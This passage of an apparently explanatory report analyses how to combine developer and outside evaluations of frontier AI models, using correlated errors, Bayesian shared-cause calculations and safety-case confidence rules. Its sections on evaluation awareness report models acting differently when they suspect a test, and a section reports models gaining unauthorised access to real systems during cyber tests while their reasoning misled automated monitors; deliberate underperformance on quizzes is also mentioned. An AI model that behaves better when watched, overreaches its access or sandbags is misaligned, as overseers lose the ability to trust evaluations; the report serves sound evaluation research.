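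Results on other tasks vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

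These studies differ too much to support a general discount, so an evaluator has to measure the overlap on its own task. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this. For instance, people might mark 100 transcripts from the evaluation and count how often both AI graders are wrong on the same one. Without the human marks, agreement between the graders can't show how often they are both wrong.

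### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can affect every evaluation at once. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the developer and all its outside evaluators will see the same good behaviour, even if they share no tasks, graders or staff.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the ability by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-model family did best. In the same study, questions that earlier researchers had selected for one model understated the awareness of others by up to 0.08, so two teams using that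 fixed set could both underestimate a model's awareness.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. Suspicion didn't necessarily cause the difference, since a model may be more likely to suspect a test when the danger is blatant. *SayDo* reports that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model guessed that it was supposed to carry out a hazardous instruction, and did so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on their answers.

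Detecting evaluation awareness is also difficult. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant, so a low score on one measure is weak evidence that a model doesn't notice tests. The AI Security Institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that counting a model's remarks about tests can be particularly misleading.

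| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test during the task | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test out of two conversations when asked | 72% | 80% |

Someone who read only the transcripts would have thought the newer model was much less aware of being tested. In its review of the same model, METR objected that Anthropic relied on artificial tests without analysing in depth how this awareness affected the model's behaviour. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Experience of real use doesn't have the same weakness, although it provides little evidence about a model that waits for a rare opportunity.

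Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model recognised its tests and partly because further testing would have taken a significant amount of time. Widely repeated accounts give only the first reason. Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it was in an evaluation. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments. In a statement written with Anthropic, Apollo said that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

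In the terms used earlier, Apollo assigned its own preliminary result a likelihood ratio of about 1. If Apollo had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, readers would probably have counted this as a second outside confirmation alongside the AI Security Institute's. The Institute did publish findings after three working days of testing, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated them. More time might have helped Apollo design less recognisable tests, so a decision-maker should ask how long an evaluator had as well as whether the model noticed it was being tested.

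### Four incidents and one supplier

In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved four different models, but all happened in test environments that one outside partner built. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the partner in the first three as the company Irregular. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

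The four incidents are closer to one failure than to four as evidence about the safety of test environments. If another developer or evaluator had used environments from the same partner, the same fault could have appeared under that organisation's name. A shared supplier is easy to overlook, because a report may name the organisation that ran a test but not the one that built it. A separate incident at the AI Security Institute does not fit this pattern, because the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

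Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. The company also repeated one of the models' errors. In July it wrote that the models appeared to have mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation, a conclusion it based on repeated statements in their reasoning. It later decided that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account. Some of its automated monitors also relied too heavily on such reasoning. When Anthropic tested them on the most serious incident, they classified the setting as simulated because of the model's reasoning and failed to catch the incident.

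The search for incidents also had a gap. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, using an AI agent to look for runs with possible internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the gap itself, but preparing for an outside investigation made it go through its records in a different way.

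Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases again shows that the search could detect incidents of that kind. But Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged, so the search could still have missed any kind of misconduct that Claude tends to excuse. METR's separate investigation will be more informative if its staff read some of the transcripts themselves or use a grader from another model family.

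### A checklist for comparing two sets of tests

Suppose the developer in the invented case reports that its model solved 5 of the 40 puzzles, and an outside body reports that the model found few of the known flaws in 12 pieces of real power grid software. Both conclude that the model cannot do X. A fuller comparison shows that the two results are less independent than the difference in tasks suggests.

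| What to compare | Developer's test | Outside test | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 40 puzzles, in environments built by a contractor | 12 real programs, in environments built by the same contractor | Partial: different tasks, same supplier |
| Method | Automated test in a simulated network | Automated test in a simulated network | High: the model could recognise both as tests |
| Grader | The developer's previous model | The same model, with people re-marking a fifth of the answers | Partial |
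| Elicitation | The developer's prompts, ten attempts | Prompts supplied by the developer, ten attempts | Complete |
| Access | Version without safeguards | The same version; no training records | High: the outsider trusts the developer that it matches the product |
| Threat model | An untrained person using the model alone | The same, taken from the developer's brief | Complete |
| People | Security engineers | Security engineers, two of them former employees of the developer | Partial |

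One complete overlap can be enough to make both results wrong, so the rows should not be added up as points. If both tests use developer prompts that fail to bring out the model's ability, new software and graders won't correct for it. How much each row matters depends on the claim. For a claim that the model lacks an ability, elicitation matters most, since poor prompts lower the score in both tests. The simulated setting would matter more for a claim that the model doesn't scheme.

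Some of the overlap is easy to remove. The outside body could write its own prompts and rerun both sets of tasks, which would also show how much the original prompts mattered. It could have people mark all the answers on the 12 programs, and ask power grid experts who are not security engineers how an attack might happen. Replacing the simulated setting would be harder. A partial substitute is to mix transcripts from the tests with transcripts from real use and ask the model to tell them apart.

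The two teams should fill in the checklist before either has results, because a developer who has seen two favourable results has a reason to describe them as independent, and one who has seen an unfavourable outside result has a reason to look for flaws only in that test.

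## Combining outside and internal results

When two tests share their prompts or their supplier, a decision-maker needs to estimate how often a shared fault would make both results wrongly favourable. They can then use Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence the second favourable result adds to the first.

Suppose the developer runs a new test of the claim "this model cannot do X", and an outside body runs another. Neither result has yet influenced the starting odds of 4 to 1. (If one had, using it again would count it twice.) As in the earlier example, each test passes 95% of the models for which the claim is true and 30% of those for which it is false. The model passes both. If the tests' errors are independent, the probability of two passes is 0.95² = 0.9025 when the claim is true and 0.30² = 0.09 when it is false, so

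joint likelihood ratio = 0.9025 / 0.09, or about 10.

The odds rise to 40 to 1, which is a confidence of about 98%.

### The effect of a shared cause

Now suppose that in 20% of the cases where the claim is false, a single cause fools both tests. It might be a set of prompts that both teams use and that fails to bring out the model's ability. Each test still passes 30% of dangerous models overall, so neither looks any worse on its own. In the other 80% of cases the tests err independently, at some rate q that makes up the rest of the 30%:

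0.20 + 0.80q = 0.30, so q = 0.125.

A dangerous model passes both tests whenever the shared cause is present, and otherwise with probability q²:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 0.2125.

The joint likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9025 / 0.2125, or about 4.2. The first pass alone has a ratio of 3.17, so the second multiplies it by only 1.34. Confidence rises from 93% after one pass to 94% after two.

Adding more tests with the same flaw barely helps. A dangerous model will still pass all of them at least 20% of the time, and a safe model can do so at most 100% of the time, so the joint likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.20, or 5. Limited access and softened reports cap the ratio in the same way.

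| Chance that a shared cause fools both tests | Dangerous models that pass both | Joint likelihood ratio | Factor added by the second pass | Confidence, starting from 80% | Ceiling for any number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | 10.0 | 3.17 | 97.6% | None |
| 5% | 11.6% | 7.8 | 2.46 | 96.9% | 20 |
| 10% | 14.4% | 6.2 | 1.97 | 96.2% | 10 |
| 20% | 21.3% | 4.2 | 1.34 | 94.4% | 5 |
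| 30% | 30.0% | 3.0 | 0.95 | 92.3% | 3.3 |

In the last row, the second pass slightly lowers confidence that the model is safe. The shared cause now accounts for every miss, so a dangerous model that passed the first test is certain to pass the second, while a safe model still has a 5% chance of failing it.

A 20% chance of a shared cause gives the two tests' errors on dangerous models a correlation of 0.58. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured a similar correlation, 0.56, among three frontier models working as graders. Their figure describes errors on single answers rather than verdicts on whole models, so the comparison shows only that an overlap of this size is plausible.

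### Why separate teams still miss the same things

Two tests can make the same errors even if the teams that design them share nothing. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for programs written by separate teams in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They define θ(x) as the proportion of programs teams might write that would fail on input x. In AI testing, x would be a dangerous model and θ(x) the proportion of test teams that would wrongly pass it.

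If two teams work independently, both fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the figure that independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%, and the extra percentage point is the variance.

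The gap can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a deliberately contrived example in which nearly all the difficulty lies in 1% of the inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two independently chosen programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often as independence predicts.

The shared cause in the earlier calculation is a special case of this result. The difficulty is 1 for a fifth of dangerous models and 0.125 for the rest, which gives a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.1225. The chance that both tests miss is 0.09 + 0.1225, or 0.2125, as before. A model that recognises tests would have a difficulty close to 1 for almost any team.

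Adding teams also has limits. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a majority vote needs seventeen programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but would need only five if the programs failed independently. In another, the system is most reliable with seven programs. Adding more makes it worse because most programmers are wrong on a few inputs, and on those inputs a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

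The formula gives an average over all the pairs of teams that might have done the work. A particular pair can do better, and a developer can look for one by choosing an outside method that is strong where its own is weak. When two tests use different methods, each has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance of the two patterns, which can be negative, replaces the variance in the formula. Suppose half of all dangerous models have a 50% chance of passing the internal test and a 10% chance of passing the outside test, and for the other half these figures are reversed. Each test still passes 30% of dangerous models, but only 5% pass both, compared with 9% if the tests were independent, so two passes have a joint ratio of about 18.

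### Two legs for one claim

Safety engineers use the term "leg" for each separate line of argument that supports a claim. A British defence standard suggested one leg based on mathematical proof and another on testing. Sometimes the legs differ only in who does the work, as when an outside body repeats a developer's assessment.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much a second leg adds in an idealised case. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in every thousand times it is called on. In the testing leg, the software runs on thousands of inputs without a failure. In the verification leg, engineers prove that it meets its specification. Both legs can mislead, because the specification may be faulty, and so may the test oracle, which checks whether each output is correct.

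In one example, each leg of the argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

Most of the difference comes from beliefs about whether the oracle and the specification are wrong together. In another example, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. With the same test results and proof, the doubt left after both legs is 0.022% if the oracle is certain to be right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it is certain to be wrong. A reader of an outside report should likewise ask how well the outside test would have worked if the developer's basic assumptions were wrong.

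### When more good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a second favourable leg makes the claim less credible.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The proof supports the claim on its own, but combining it with the tests removes much of the support they gave. Littlewood and Wright assume, as a precaution, that any program passes verification against a wrong specification. Against a correct one, few programs pass unless they are perfect, and the expert in this example thinks perfect programs are rare, so fewer than 1% of programs would pass. A successful proof therefore suggests that the specification may be wrong, and the expert's probability that it is wrong rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after both the tests and the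 proof. The expert also believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the 10,006 tests lose much of their value.

Littlewood and Wright found these figures by numerical search, and they concede that some look unrealistic as an expert's beliefs. They take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. They failed to find the reverse case, in which tests lower the confidence a proof has established, although in one example the tests raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

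Suppose an outside team reports that a model found none of the flaws in 12 real programs, including simple ones that much older models find. Taken alone, the result supports the claim that the model cannot find such flaws. But a score that low suggests the test environment was broken, and if the same contractor built the developer's test environment, the developer's own result is also in doubt.

A long run of agreement can also be suspicious. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography. They find that once they allow for a systemic failure that affects all the evidence, certainty can fall as the evidence appears to get stronger.

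The base example shows how. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flaw makes every test pass every model, safe or dangerous. If the flaw is absent, the tests err independently, and each passes 93.75% of safe models and 12.5% of dangerous ones. The overall pass rates are still 95% and 30%, and

likelihood ratio of n passes = (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.9375ⁿ) / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125ⁿ).

| Passes in a row | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 80% |
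|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 4.26 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 3.10 | 92.5% |
| 50 | 1.16 | 82.3% |

Working tests would eventually raise a false alarm. After 50 passes without one, the most likely explanation is that the tests can't fail any model, so confidence that the model can't do X falls almost to where it started. This happens only if false alarms occur independently in each test. One automated test run 50 times with the same settings would give the same result every time, whether or not the test worked. A developer can check for the flaw directly by running the tests on a model known to be able to do X.

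### Rules for a whole argument

A safety case contains many claims, so an assessor who wants an overall figure needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to multiply the confidences, but this is correct only when the argument depends on every claim and the claims are independent. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplication for general use, and instead choose a rule based on how the claims relate to one another. The table applies their rules to three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, where doubt means 1 minus confidence.

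| Relation between the claims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The argument needs all three, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | At least 0.55 |
| The argument needs all three, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply each confidence given the earlier claims (here 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Take an average weighted by risk (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.865 |
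| All support one claim, and the strongest covers everything the others do | Take the highest confidence | 0.90 |
| All support one claim, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

Internal and outside results for the same claim belong in the last two rows. If the outside body only repeated part of the developer's work, the combined confidence is the highest single confidence. If its sources of error are separate from the developer's, the combined doubt is the product of the individual doubts. Most real pairs fall between these two cases, which can give very different figures. Two results that each give 49% confidence combine to 49% if they overlap completely and 74% if they are independent.

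Bloomfield and Rushby treat doubt about independence as a separate factor, which can make the combined confidence too low. In their example, tests give 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. The assessor is only 90% sure that they are, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from the tests alone, which would remain even if the two methods overlapped completely. A better figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

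A Bayesian network can represent partial overlap directly. It is a diagram of which uncertain facts influence which others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. The shared-cause calculation is a very small network, and Littlewood and Wright used a larger one. The drawback is complexity. Even their simplified model has 12 adjustable quantities besides the threshold in the claim, and they were surprised by how hard it was to understand. Software also cannot derive the network from the safety case, because an ordinary argument leaves out the dependencies the network must contain.

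Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of a belief uncommitted. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) give the example of an indicator light, with a belief of 0.2 that it is on, 0.5 that it is off, and 0.3 uncommitted. This suits outside evaluators, who often lack the access to judge a claim either way. However, their own model sets disbelief to zero for every piece of evidence, so an unfavourable outside result could reduce belief in a claim without adding any disbelief.

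Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their beliefs, discarding contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest. Two tests that each assign a belief of 0.7 to the same claim and leave 0.3 unassigned give a combined belief of 0.91. The result would be the same if the second test were a copy of the first, so the rule is unsuitable for overlapping evidence.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised a different objection, about sources that disagree. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so after scaling it receives a belief of 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. This happens because each doctor completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis. If each leaves just 1% open, the tumour drops to 1.5% and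 the other two diagnoses get 49% each. An assessor who uses the rule should therefore never let a source rule anything out entirely.

Subjective logic extends the same idea and has several rules for combining opinions. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply it to whole safety arguments. An opinion based on r favourable and s unfavourable observations has

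belief = r / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Herd and colleagues recommend cumulative fusion for independent evidence, averaging fusion for dependent evidence, and weighted fusion when the sources differ in confidence. Cumulative fusion adds the observations together, averaging fusion takes their mean, and weighted fusion takes a mean that gives more weight to the less uncertain source.

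| Rule | Belief from 8 internal and 8 outside observations | Belief from 18 internal and 2 outside observations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal result alone | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Weighted fusion | 0.80 | 0.86 |

All the observations in the table are favourable. Averaging works when two equally strong results overlap completely, because the second adds no information and belief should stay at 0.80. When one result is much weaker, averaging sets belief too low. A small outside test that repeats part of a large internal one should not reduce belief from 0.90 to 0.83, so it is better to use the stronger result in that case.

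When the results partly overlap, the right method depends on what they share. If six of the eight outside observations came from the developer's own transcripts, the assessor can drop those six and add the other two, which gives a belief of 10 / 12, or 0.83. If the two teams share a fault such as poor prompts, it affects every observation, so dropping some of them doesn't remove it. Of these methods, only the shared-cause calculation or a larger Bayesian network fits that case. An assessor who can't estimate the overlap should use only the stronger of the two results.

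### How confidence sank towards zero

In their 2025 study of a cyber misuse case, Barrett and colleagues tried two of these rules on a fragment of a real argument about new kinds of cyberattack, which nobody can test for in advance. The fragment's conclusion is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three claims: monitoring detects any new attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues gave these claims illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 based on the evidence, and added doubts about four supporting conditions.

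Multiplying all the confidence values gave an overall confidence of 0.2. Adding up the doubts gave a total above 1, which would make confidence negative, so it was set to zero.

Barrett and colleagues attribute much of this decline to the rules. Both rules treat every claim as necessary and equally important, and neither can represent that the same staff and budget may support all three steps. Any additional claim lowers the total unless it is certain. A developer that makes a better case by stating its assumptions therefore scores lower than one that leaves them unstated. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

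Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example with their newer rules. After allowing for the conditions on each step, they put the confidences at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step depends on the one before, so multiplying the confidences gives the exact total, 22%. The zero was only a lower bound. The 22% was low because the starting figures were low, and no choice of rule would have changed that. If those figures were real, the developer should improve its monitoring. An outside exercise that raised confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would bring the total to 41%.

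### What the numbers are good for

Many engineers distrust such totals altogether. Patrick Graydon and C. Michael Holloway reviewed twelve methods for quantifying confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, five use Bayesian networks and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples to the methods and warned that numbers give a false sense of precision.

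Bloomfield and Rushby say their new rules avoid these counterexamples, but it is easy to construct one for averaging. In an argument that some software is correct, they average 97% confidence that it passed its tests, 99% that the specification is right and 92% that the oracle is sound, which gives 96%. If confidence in the oracle fell to zero, the average would still be 65%, even though a worthless oracle makes the test results meaningless. They reply that an assessor must check the logic first, and an argument with a worthless oracle would fail that check before any calculation. This reply works for a plainly false claim, but less well for a doubtful one. They also recommend using a network when the parts of an argument depend on each other in complicated ways, as these do.

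There are historical examples for and against putting numbers on uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a number would have prevented. But before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' unquantified worries about the seals.

The best reply to the critics is that a calculation can be useful even if nobody believes the total. Guiochet and colleagues vary each input to see which has the most influence on the conclusion. In their manifesto for Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby find "what if" experiments with networks enlightening, although they generally advise against numbers. One of their later networks, with figures they describe as "plucked from the air", models a software test that passes 98.5% of correct programs and 33.1% of incorrect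 ones. If the team must first confirm that the specification is testable, the figures become 99.5% and 13.3%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 3.0 to 7.5. The comparison shows that checking the specification may be worth more than running extra tests, even though neither ratio is credible in itself.

The same approach works for the two tests in the invented case. Suppose the developer can make only one improvement. It could commission a third test with the same prompts, make the outside test flawless apart from the shared cause, or have the outside body write its own prompts. The last option cuts the chance of a shared cause by three-quarters but leaves the outside test no more accurate overall.

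| Option | Joint ratio if the shared cause is now 20% | Joint ratio if it is now 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.25 | 6.25 |
| A third test with the same prompts | 4.25 | 7.80 |
| An outside test flawless apart from the shared cause | 4.75 | 9.50 |
| New prompts | 7.79 | 8.80 |

At 20%, new prompts are clearly the best choice and a third test is a waste of money. At 10%, the flawless test is slightly better than new prompts. None of these ratios belongs in a safety case, since the pass rates behind them are invented. But they show that, before spending the money, the developer should get a better estimate of how often the current prompts would hide an ability from both tests.

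## Whether outside findings can support a claim or only defeat it

The calculations so far have treated an outside pass as evidence for the developer's claim. Some people who study safety cases suspect instead that an outside finding can damage a case but can't strengthen it, because testers who find nothing may not have looked hard enough. If they are right, an outside fail in the base example should still count 14 to 1 against the claim, but the likelihood ratio of a pass should be 1 instead of 3.17.

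### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater's effect depends on what it attacks. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, drawn from philosophical work on arguments that new information can overturn. Its example is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Harry's citizenship | The invented AI case |
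|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry gave up his citizenship. | An outside tester gets the model to guide an untrained person to a flaw in real power grid software. |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was really born in London. | The test software crashed during half of the puzzles, so 5 is not a valid score. |
| Undercutting | The step between them | His parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, so being born there did not make him British. | Finding flaws in grid software takes different skills from the puzzles, so a model could do X and still solve only 5. |

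Undermining and undercutting defeaters remove a reason to believe the claim, but only a rebutting defeater shows that it is false. Harry could still be British if he was born in London, and the model might still be unable to do X if the puzzles are a poor test of it. If a pass raised a developer's confidence from 80% to 93%, and an outsider then shows that the pass was worthless as evidence, confidence should go back to 80%. A fail would have lowered it from 80% to 22%.

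Outside tests can produce all three kinds. A reviewer who runs no tests can rebut a general premise with a counterexample, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case did with the CrowdStrike outage, but cannot easily show that a particular model can do X. Such a reviewer will mostly find faults in the evidence or the reasoning. Terms vary between writers, and Bloomfield and Rushby also use "undercutting" for inadequate evidence.

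### The case for defeat only

One successful attempt shows that a model can do something, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Barrett and colleagues raised the same doubt about the tests in DeepMind's case. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that one strong objection is enough to defeat a safety case. They compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs only one vulnerability and the defender has to guard against all of them.

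Weak elicitation makes the problem worse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) acknowledges that unknown prompts or supporting software could bring out more dangerous behaviour, and recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. A lower bound can disprove a claim that a model lacks an ability, but can't prove it. If a developer claims that a model can't solve 12 puzzles, a test in which it solves 14 disproves the claim, but a test in which it solves 5 doesn't prove it, because the model might solve more with better prompts or software.

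Outside evaluators also see only part of the system, and often only one model at one point in time. Barrett and colleagues describe routes to harm in which one model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. A test of the later model alone would not reveal how the earlier model had weakened those systems.

A developer that can cite a passed outside evaluation may also stop taking responsibility for its own safety case. It has less reason to look for faults if it expects outsiders to find them, and they may do so too late. Bloomfield and Rushby consider diligent external reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. But they add that such reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Miotti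 and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk sectors. Outsiders could then concentrate on challenging that evidence.

None of these writers states outright that outside findings can only defeat a claim. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein come closest in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), where they call a successful test result "by itself, meaningless". They are writing about tests in general, whoever runs them, and their own method still allows such a result a good deal of meaning.

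### Why a pass must count for something

Engineers who build safety cases from several arguments, or "legs", take the opposite view. According to Goodenough and colleagues' summary, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright hold that a claim deserves more confidence when independent arguments support it. An outside test that uses a different method could be one of these legs. Righetti, whom *International Agreements on AI Safety* also cites, is even more optimistic about favourable results. He thinks a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

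A short proof settles part of this dispute. Let a be the share of safe models that fail a test and b the share of dangerous models that fail it, where failing means reaching the danger threshold. Every model that doesn't fail passes, so

likelihood ratio of a fail = a / b

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − a) / (1 − b).

A fail counts against the claim only if safe models fail the test less often than dangerous ones. Safe models must then also pass more often, so a pass must raise confidence in the claim somewhat. A pass-or-fail test whose result always becomes public can therefore support the claim as well as defeat it.

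Bloomfield and Rushby mention a measure of evidence by Kemeny and Oppenheim that shows why a fail is stronger evidence than a pass in the base example. It takes the probabilities of a result for the two kinds of model and divides their difference by their sum. A pass scores (0.95 − 0.30) / (0.95 + 0.30), or 0.52, and a fail scores (0.05 − 0.70) / (0.05 + 0.70), or −0.87. The differences, 0.65 and −0.65, are always equal and opposite, so the fail's score is further from zero only because its sum is smaller. The sum is smaller because a fail is the rarer result for both kinds of model taken together.

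The proof leaves open how much a pass should count. That depends on the test, as these invented figures show.

| Test | Safe models that fail | Dangerous models that fail | Strength of a fail against the claim | Strength of a pass for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base example | 5% | 70% | 14 to 1 | 3.17 to 1 |
| A test with weak elicitation | 1% | 10% | 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| An easy quiz on knowledge that X requires | 60% | 99% | 1.65 to 1 | 40 to 1 |

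Weak elicitation makes a test very close to defeat-only. It catches so few dangerous models that a pass is almost no evidence of safety, but a fail is still alarming. People who have mostly seen tests like this have good reason to distrust passes. The easy quiz fits Righetti's description. Nearly every dangerous model does well on it, but so do many harmless ones, so a good score means little and a bad score is strong evidence of safety. The developer would have to justify the 99% figure behind that evidence, because a dangerous model that refused to answer, or deliberately answered badly, would also get a bad score.

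Tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability, but evidence can support a claim without proving it. Most failing results aren't proof either, because they could be false alarms. Developers may still neglect their own safety cases once they have a pass, but that doesn't change how strongly the pass supports the claim.

### When there is no pass to report

The proof assumes that a test has two possible results, defined in advance, and that readers will hear about whichever one occurs. Much outside work doesn't meet these assumptions.

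An open-ended search for faults has no agreed stopping point. If a team attacks the model until it succeeds and only then publishes, all its reports will be unfavourable, and before then it can say only that it hasn't succeeded yet. If the team may stop whenever it likes, a clean report might mean that it gave up after a few hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby found a similar problem in claims about reliability. Almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way don't count. They therefore replace the claim that a system "passed N tests" with the stricter claim that it met N demands in a row and had no other failures. An outside team can do something similar by fixing its budget and end date before it starts and promising to publish whatever it has found by then. This makes its search a pass-or-fail test, so the proof applies.

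Null results also lose their value when nobody reports them. Independent researchers who attack a public model often publish their successes but not their failures. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 10% chance that anybody ran the test from the base example, and knows that a tester would publish only a fail. The probability of silence is then 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 99.5%, if the model is safe, and 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 93%, if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio of silence is about 1.07, so silence barely supports the claim, while a published fail still counts 14 to 1 against it. For this reader, the researchers' work can do little except defeat the claim. This is the reverse of the selective reporting described earlier, because here the favourable results are unpublished, and a model that many people have attacked without success gets almost no credit for it.

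Reviewers who only look for gaps cannot give a favourable verdict. Nearly every safety case has gaps, so they will find some whether the claim is true or false, and finding some is weak evidence either way. A short list could mean that the case is good or that the reviewers had little time. The specific gaps matter more than their number, since any one of them might be a serious defeater. The review can also support the claim if the reviewers state which steps they checked and found sound, as Barrett and colleagues partly did when they rated DeepMind's evidence.

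### Support by removing doubts

Goodenough and colleagues argue that a successful test is meaningless by itself because people should first decide what doubt it removes. Their method, eliminative argument, starts from a list of reasons why a claim might be false or unjustified, and confidence in the claim grows as evidence removes those reasons. Francis Bacon proposed the underlying idea in 1620, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later developed it.

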